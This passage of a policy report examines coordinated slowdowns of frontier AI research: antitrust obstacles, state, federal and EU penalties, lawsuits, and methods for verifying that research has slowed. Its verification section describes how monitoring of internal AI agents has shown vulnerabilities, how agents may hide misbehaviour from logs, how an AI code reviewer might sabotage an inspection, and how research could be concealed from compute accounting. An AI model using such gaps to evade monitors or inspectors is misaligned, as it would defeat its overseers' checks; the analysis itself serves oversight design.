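The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow companies to coordinate on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. As of mid-September, none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, Nylen (2026) reported in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance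 on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*. The original guidance, from 2014, covers technical information about threats and offers little help to companies that want to agree to slow down.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, told The Verge that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". A company can make its own product safer without consulting anyone, but Kanter's argument doesn't address a company's fear that slowing down alone will let someone less careful take the lead.

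On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent.

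The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow, and Google went on releasing models. That looks more like an exchange of opinions than a pact. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work helps the plaintiffs more, though working together on safety isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. Even a weak case costs money to defend, and this one gives companies a reason to be careful about asking for permission in public.

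### Routes to lawful coordination

Talks between the companies would be easier to defend if officials convened them, kept the agenda to safety and stopped anyone from disclosing commercial plans, but an unlawful agreement would still be unlawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly, does not give those companies immunity either.

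The companies could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, and several suggested such a letter. The process often takes months, according to Just Security. That may be fine for a standing rule on testing, but it is too slow for an emergency pause. The letter would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, although courts may find official guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

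General guidance is also missing. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had not issued any by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In the old guidelines, the agencies promised not to challenge most research ventures that faced at least three independent rival efforts. That promise would have been little use for a pact meant to include every important rival.

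A statutory safe harbour would give firmer protection. In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate defences against defined national security risks. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presented it as a way to stop China from stealing American technology. According to PolicyRisk, companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only for security, and the Attorney General could still seek an injunction against them. The bill is designed to help American companies stay ahead, so it is an unlikely basis for an agreement to slow down.

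Felstead would amend the research act to cover safety pauses directly. A pause would have to respond to a specific danger, and companies would have to agree on it through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This is the most promising way to legalise a private pact, because courts could distinguish a temporary response to a failed test from a permanent limit on competition. But Congress would have to pass the amendment, and it could instead impose a pause itself.

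Companies don't need permission to make similar commitments unilaterally. Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period alone, and any rival could copy it. Courts don't treat similar behaviour as a conspiracy merely because each company is watching the others, but each company has to decide independently. If Anthropic promised to wait only if Google did, and Google then promised the same, a plaintiff could describe the two promises as an offer and an acceptance. The companies also couldn't negotiate a common threshold or a penalty for leaving, so unilateral commitments are the safest option legally but also the easiest to abandon.

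### A waiver would not apply in Europe

European competition law applies to agreements that affect the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit the pace of research closely fits that description.

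The European Commission also does not need to prove a formal agreement. It can act against exchanges of information or concerted practices, in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A senior Commission official made this point about pricing algorithms in March, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). If companies privately discussed their plans before announcing separate waiting periods, calling the announcements unilateral might not protect them.

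In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

EU law allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. Companies could argue that safer AI is a form of progress, but they would have to show that a milder restriction could not achieve it. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support pacing. Her invitation does not exempt them from competition law, but it suggests that the Commission might be willing to consider an exemption.

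### Would a pact protect the companies already in front?

The objection that a pact would entrench the leading companies applies even if Amodei is sincere. Frontier developers spend so much partly because their rivals do. If they all slowed down together, each could spend less without losing its place, and customers would have no better alternative. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is much the same benefit that a cartel offers its members.

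The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* extends the argument to verification by comparing embedded evaluators with the published freight rates that American railway cartels once lobbied for. Published rates let cartel members discover when another member was secretly offering discounts. The comparison is apt because inspection helps hold a pact together whether its purpose is safety or profit.

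The companies writing a standard could also use it against challengers. AI Central points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model can pass it. Tests and audits also take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

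Defenders of pacing can reply that limiting the leaders' speed would shrink their lead. If the leaders slowed to half their previous pace, a challenger six months behind that kept going at full speed would catch up in a year. A waiting period or a cap on research computing that applied only at the frontier would therefore help smaller companies, at least until they reached the frontier. Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups. Embedded evaluators do not require rivals to agree on anything.

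The reply works better for speed limits than for testing and certification, which can burden a challenger without slowing the leaders. It also answers only part of the objection. Once the challenger caught up, the same limit would apply to it, so it could not overtake the leaders. Customers would lose some of the benefits of competition among model developers, which Ferguson described in August as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

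Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous unrestrained research is, and the companies that would profit from a slowdown are poorly placed to judge that for everyone else. Gomez's complaint would be much weaker against a limit that public officials wrote after hearing from smaller developers. If the limit were law, the companies would not need a waiver to obey it.

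## What could punish a developer that breaks the standard?

Nobody in the United States can yet fine a company simply for improving its AI too quickly. Regulators, customers and investors can act when a company breaks its promises, but state frontier AI laws cap fines at $3 million per violation. Consumer, securities and European law allow much larger penalties, though none of them clearly covers a broken promise about a company's internal research.

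### Publicity, resignations and expulsion

The weakest sanctions don't require a law. Employees can resign and explain why, journalists can report a breach, and job candidates can work elsewhere. These sanctions can apply to unreleased research, because staff see work that outsiders don't. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which added to the pressure on lawmakers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

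The financial cost of bad publicity seems small so far. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. By November it was planning a stock-market listing that could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* in Tom's Guide. Many other factors drove that valuation, but investors didn't regard the broken pledge as a disaster.

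Employees who speak up also have limited protection. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. But it protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to officials or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer who worked on capabilities and told a newspaper about a broken promise would not be protected.

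A standards body could expel a member that broke its rules, and those rules could cover unreleased models. But unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer expelled from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could stay in business, and it would no longer have to follow the rules.

### Contracts with suppliers, customers and insurers

Even without new legislation, a contract can penalize a developer for breaking the standard. If a developer used a new model earlier than the standard allows, a cloud supplier could have the right to cut off its computing power, and a large customer could have the right to cancel. Either clause could cover research done before a model's release.

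Any contractual penalty would probably be modest, because US courts generally refuse to enforce one far above the other party's likely loss. If a developer starts its research ten days early, its cloud supplier loses nothing and may sell more computing power. Suspending service would hurt the developer more, but the supplier would lose revenue. Suspension is also little threat to Google, which runs its own data centres.

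Governments are also customers, and losing their business could matter to a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. But the evaluation would examine the system as the agency used it, so a company could break a promise about its research and still sell the resulting system to the government.

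Insurers disciplined nuclear utilities by charging badly run plants more, but they may struggle to do the same with AI developers. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a complaint described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). An insurer can't use the price of a policy to discourage a risk it won't cover. It could still charge a developer that ignored its own safety rules more for ordinary cover, such as for losses when a customer is hacked.

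### Deception and securities claims

Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. To enforce this law against a developer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that the developer's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's waiting period, although a bank or hospital might. The FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine for a first deception of this kind. It can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

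States can go further. California prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law, so penalties can grow large when a company misleads many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Florida has already brought a misrepresentation claim against an AI developer, suing OpenAI in June over statements about ChatGPT's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

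Breaking a promise doesn't by itself make the promise a lie, however, so prosecutors would have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it went on claiming to comply after it had stopped. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop unsafe work "as required per our preparedness framework". If OpenAI repeated that statement while ignoring the framework, the repetition would be easier to challenge than the original promise.

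Shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements that affected the price they paid. The rules are strictest for the documents for a new share offering, where investors don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If a false statement about safety in those documents led to a 1% fall in the share price of a $1.4 trillion company, the company would lose $14 billion in market value. Only some shareholders could recover their losses, but the claims could still be much larger than any fine under the state AI laws.

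Securities law protects investors, so it may not punish a breach that investors like. A company that secretly uses its best model early may get a better product sooner, and its shares may rise. Shareholders would have a claim only if the price fell when the truth came out, perhaps because the model had caused an accident or regulators had stepped in.

### Laws that oblige a company to follow its own policy

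SB 53 comes closest to making a voluntary promise enforceable. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evading control.

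The framework must cover risks from models in internal use, so the law applies to research before a model is released. Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public can't see the summaries. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

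The law also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a voluntary standard could become legally enforceable. If the Standards Authority adopted a waiting period and a member wrote it into its framework as a duty, the Attorney General could punish the member for breaking it, even though the Authority could not.

A company can avoid this by keeping strict promises out of the legal document. OpenAI, for example, uses its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law, and keeps it separate from the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. A prosecutor might argue that the two documents together make up OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI has made that argument harder by naming only one as its framework under SB 53.

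SB 53 also covers statements outside the framework. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This rule could apply to a company that announced a waiting period, broke it, and kept telling the public it was waiting.

Companies may rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. On one reading of the law, a company could drop its waiting period on Monday, use the new model on Tuesday, and tell the public almost a month later. A court might decide that the old framework applies until the company publishes the new one, but the law is unclear on this.

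New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes the same duty to follow a published framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late.

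Illinois adds an outside check by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to do so, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that preceded final passage, sets the same maximum fines as New York. The duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, must get access to unredacted material, and must describe any material departure from the requirements. An annual audit could reveal that a developer had broken a waiting period, but the successor model might be on sale by then.

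In all three states, only the Attorney General can seek these fines. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's act does not expressly bar them, Wilson Sonsini notes, so a citizen or rival has a little more room to ask a court for an injunction.

### The European Union's larger fines

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models that could cause systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. Providers must test and secure these models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider for breaking the Act, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or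 order the provider to withdraw it.

These penalties are large enough to worry any developer, but a company that used a model only for its own research would probably owe few of the duties they enforce until it sold the model, or a product built on it, in the EU. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's development, so the Commission could look back at what happened before release. Because EU law sets no waiting period, the Commission would have to show that using the model early was a failure to manage systemic risk.

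The state fines are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. The table uses an illustrative company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027; Illinois's act, from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million each | 11 minutes, then 32 minutes |
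| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, here $1.5 billion | 11 days |

A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the state laws treat as a large developer, would earn $1 million in about 18 hours. California cut its maximum fine from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original maximums would have cost the company in the table less than a day's revenue per violation.

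### Asking a court to stop development

Unlike these fines, a court order can halt the research. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They want an immediate injunction banning each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Existing products could stay on the market.

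The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law, and their claims don't require the companies to have broken a promise. They argue that the companies endanger public health, create a public nuisance and violate the state's policy of promoting safe AI. They cite the attack on Hugging Face, the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, and a California law that prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

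To sue under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which strengthens this part of the case. The nonprofits will have a harder time persuading a judge to freeze five companies' research because of disasters that haven't happened. The judge would also need a way to decide when one model is "more capable" than another, and the industry hasn't agreed on one.

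If the nonprofits won, the injunction would solve two problems that voluntary standards leave unsolved. It would stop all five companies at once, so none would gain by waiting for the others to slow down, and any company that ignored it would be in contempt of court. But Chinese developers and any American company outside the suit could continue.

States are asking for narrower orders against OpenAI. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Their allegations about harm are easier to connect to existing law than the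 order they want on self-improvement.

### Laws that governments are considering

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks. It would also have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak one.

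The fines would also accumulate daily, at up to $1 million per violation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their records at any time. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development or internal use of the model. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

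This would give an official clear power over research before release. But the government could use it only in an emergency, and no other federal body could restrict a model on those grounds. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A company that broke its waiting period would face only the daily fine unless its model was also about to cause a disaster.

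The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a vote in December as part of a larger package. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

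In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would go further than the FRONTIER Act on pace. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement, to keep it short of full RSI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the government could block models that testers found unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models. Under such a law, breaking the waiting period would be an offence whatever the company had written in its own framework.

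Critics doubt both the proposal and Anthropic's commitment to it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks it would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably judge the dangers of individual models, so official approval might only make risky work look safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the ideas but points out that the one federal bill Anthropic had backed would have limited the government's power to block models. Amodei has promised to make legislation on all five principles one of his top priorities, so critics can judge his sincerity by whether he backs a strong bill when one comes up.

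OpenAI's June blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" for companies that break safety rules, but it would not let the federal evaluator approve or block releases. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a penalty.

Australia announced a plan to regulate frontier AI companies on 10 November, the day it released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to maintain security at every stage of development, manage serious risks, admit independent evaluators, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new rules. None of these duties limits the pace of research. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier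 AI* (2026). The government has not set the size of the penalties or a start date, and it has not defined a frontier company.

### Using a new model on day 5

Suppose a company promises to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, but its researchers start on day 5, skipping the last ten days of the wait. If the new model makes them 20% faster, they save about 1.7 days of work. If each day is worth $10 million to the company, it gains about $17 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the company would have to expect a penalty of more than $67 million for the breach to be unprofitable.

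If the promised wait is only an internal policy, managers can discipline researchers who start early, but the managers may have approved the early start themselves. An employee could resign or tell the press. Legal penalties become possible if the company has announced the wait and keeps claiming to follow it after breaking it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is at least public, and Amodei hopes to "formalize" it over time.

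If the wait is a binding part of the company's published framework under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law is unclear on whether ten days of early use count as one violation or ten. If they count as ten, the maximum would be $10 million. Once their laws apply, New York and Illinois could each add up to $28 million, counting the first day at $1 million and the other nine at $3 million each. If all three states won the maximum, they would collect $66 million, just short of the amount needed. The company could argue that its researchers were doing safety work, which Anthropic's version of the wait allows.

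If the standard were a membership rule, the standards body could censure or expel a developer that broke it, or collect damages if members had agreed to pay them. To avoid paying, the developer could argue that the rule was an illegal agreement among competitors to slow down. The states could act only if the developer had also put the rule in its framework.

If a statute imposed the wait, the company could not rewrite the rule or withdraw from it, and a regulator could ask a court to stop the research on day 6. The legislature would set the fine. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, a ten-day violation would cost $10 million, which is too little. At the bill's rate for defying an emergency order, it would cost $100 million. A fine of 3% of the company's $50 billion turnover would be $1.5 billion.

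A company that pays even a large fine keeps the work it did in those ten days. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with customers' pictures. A pacing law could let a regulator order a developer to discard a successor trained with an early model's help. Losing the successor might cost the developer far more than $67 million, though its researchers would still remember which ideas had worked.

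## How could outsiders check that research has slowed?

A penalty deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the breach. An outsider with access to a company's logs, code and staff could probably check most of a promise to slow research, provided the company does the work on computers it has declared. Research on undeclared computers would be much harder to find, and most technical methods for checking computers are not ready. For now, the companies decide which outsiders to admit and can restrict what they publish.

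### What an inspector would need to see

An inspector checking a 14-day waiting period has to know which model version each research job used, and when. Checking a cap on research computing requires a count of chip-hours and some way to tell research from customer use. To check a rule on human review, the inspector needs evidence of what people read before they approved a result.

Under any of these rules, the inspector also has to look for work that has moved to another model, a subsidiary or a rented data centre. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, for example, most of the computing power taken from Astra-class models went to other work, which an inspector watching only those models would have missed.

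Outsiders can learn very little about this from a finished model. The company in the earlier example, which used its new model ten days too soon, gained about 1.7 days, or 2% of a 90-day development cycle. Benchmark scores are too imprecise to show a change that small. When METR used them to estimate Anthropic's pace, it got 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders who see only public models can miss much larger changes. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

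Outsiders could also test a company's internal models for gains that its declared research doesn't explain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks this eleventh of twelve ways to monitor a known developer. Nobody can predict well how capable a model should become from a given amount of computing power and data, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to investigate, not proof of a breach. A low score is even less informative, because models increasingly recognise when they're being tested and evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

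### Twenty-eight methods

A paper by Aaron Scher of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 28 methods that could help governments check that development of superintelligence has halted. He sorts the methods into groups and ranks those in each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. Scher has also co-written a draft international agreement to halt such development.

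| Target | Methods, highest priority first | Scher's view of their readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; orders from national leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work would be straightforward; lie detectors are unreliable |
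| Declared companies | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; statements signed by several employees; advance registration of research; review before publication; training for researchers; records on request; model tests; secured workplaces | Signed statements and training are cheap; records are easier to arrange than resident auditors; AI code review still has to be made trustworthy |
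| Declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of models' inputs and outputs; review of training data; classification of chip activity; limiting chips to approved models | Significant research needed first |
| Spread of AI that can do AI research | Preventing its development; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data | Useful, but not verification in the usual sense |

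A voluntary standards body could write most of the methods for checking declared companies into a contract and set up a channel for whistleblowers, but it couldn't issue search warrants or run a spy network.

A slowdown is harder to check than a halt in one respect. During a halt, any new training method on a monitored computer is evidence of a violation. A slowdown allows new methods, so inspectors have to work out whether companies are inventing them too fast or with a model they promised not to use yet.

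Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the verification approaches they covered needed years of research and development. But they thought governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice, because physical access to a data centre can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

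### Counting computing power

In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. They check the register, for example by rerunning some of the jobs or by comparing the entries with the chips' power use. Finally, they subtract the chip-hours they have verified from the total available and judge whether the remainder would be enough for a violation.

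Verifying how chips are used works much better for large training runs than for research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors verify 98% of those hours. The other 1.44 million are equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month, which is far too little for a frontier training run. But Scher cites Barnett's estimate that about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. The unverified 2% would be enough to run 250 experiments of that size at once.

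Compute accounting is more useful at the next stage of research. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so developers have to test the promising ones on more chips, and inspectors are more likely to notice those larger tests.

The purpose of a computing job is harder to establish than its size. A model that answers customers' questions and a model that writes training data for its successor can look the same from outside, so inspectors could raise false alarms or miss violations. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would struggle to classify jobs from power use alone if a government were trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors tell what a job is for.

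The register would also expose how a company divides its chips between products, training and experiments. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Rerunning jobs exposes even more, and Scher and Thiergart call for a data centre that both sides trust with the material, though they consider this "a tall order".

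They are more hopeful about two changes to hardware. One is to limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group, which is enough for answering customers but not for joining a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. It suits chips that a company has set aside for customers, though it wouldn't hinder an eight-chip experiment, which would fit inside one group.

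A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Both methods are meant to work even against governments that want to cheat. A company would be easier to check, especially if it rents its chips, because the cloud supplier has its own record of what it provided. Google runs its own data centres, so inspectors there would have no supplier's records to compare with Google's.

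### Reading the code and the logs

The best evidence that a developer has kept to a waiting period is the record of who used each model and for what. If researchers gave the new model a training problem on day 5, a complete record would show it within days, before the developer could gain much of a secret lead.

Many developers already run automated classifiers on user requests to catch prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to those uses, but hard to prove to an outside inspector that the classifiers check every request. A user or a model could also disguise research as something else.

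Automated code review could go further, with an AI system reading a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and reporting only whether it had found something prohibited. Because the inspectors would never see the code, this would expose fewer secrets than human review. But the inspectors would have to trust the AI, and Scher warns that someone might trick it or that it might sabotage the inspection. They would also need proof that every required review took place.

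Even an accurate reviewer could produce too many false alarms. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes a day, ten of which break the rules, and the reviewer correctly classifies 99% of violations and 99% of permitted changes. It will flag about ten violations and 100 permitted changes, so someone will have to read about 110 warnings a day, of which only about 9% will be correct. Anthropic's exemption for safety research would make this worse, since the same code may serve both safety and capability work.

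A company could also sign its records cryptographically, which would stop it from quietly altering them later, but it could still leave something out from the start.

METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, each about three weeks long, that tested the systems AI companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. The exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, both found new vulnerabilities. The systems are meant to catch misbehaving agents, but an inspector who relied on the same logs to check whether research had slowed could miss whatever the agents had managed to hide.

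Logs are weakest as evidence of human review. They can show that an engineer had a summary open for 40 seconds and approved it at 3:14 p.m., but not whether the engineer understood it.

### What staff can reveal

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. METR's November study of Anthropic included about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of subjects but left out particularly sensitive ones. Staff could describe how they were using AI, which benchmark scores alone couldn't have shown.

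Staff are less reliable when estimating how much a model speeds up their work. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. An inspector checking a waiting period would learn more by asking staff which model they used on a recent day than by asking how much faster it made them.

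Interviews need little technology, but outsiders must be able to speak to staff without a manager in the room. Interviews can expose any secret the employee knows. They also depend on the company's cooperation unless a law compels it. When METR (2025) reviewed an early Anthropic risk report, all its non-public evidence came from Anthropic, in the form of internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

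A cheaper method is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no prohibited research is happening. Scher doubts that this would stop a highly competent cheater. But cheating would then require several people to lie in writing, and each of them could later become a witness.

Whistleblowers are at the top of Scher's list of ways to detect secret projects. They can reveal facts that no register contains, including that the register itself is false. A reporting channel costs little and doesn't intrude on anyone else. But whistleblowers may misunderstand the part of a project they have seen, or hold a grudge, so investigators need other evidence to confirm their reports.

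Scher's model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, an informant would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from a $1 million fine under California's SB 53. That is probably much less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer would risk in salary and shares.

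Even a modest chance of a leak makes cheating less profitable. If evaluators would catch a breach one time in four, and an employee would independently report it one time in five, the company would be caught 40% of the time. The penalty needed to make a $17 million breach unprofitable would then fall from about $67 million with evaluators alone to about $42 million.

Automation may leave fewer human witnesses to the research. A project that once needed fifty engineers, any of whom might object to it, may need only a few if AI agents do the work. Scher adds that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

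### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

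The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they don't know what the researchers disclosed. The two accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and every developer has legitimate secrets to protect.

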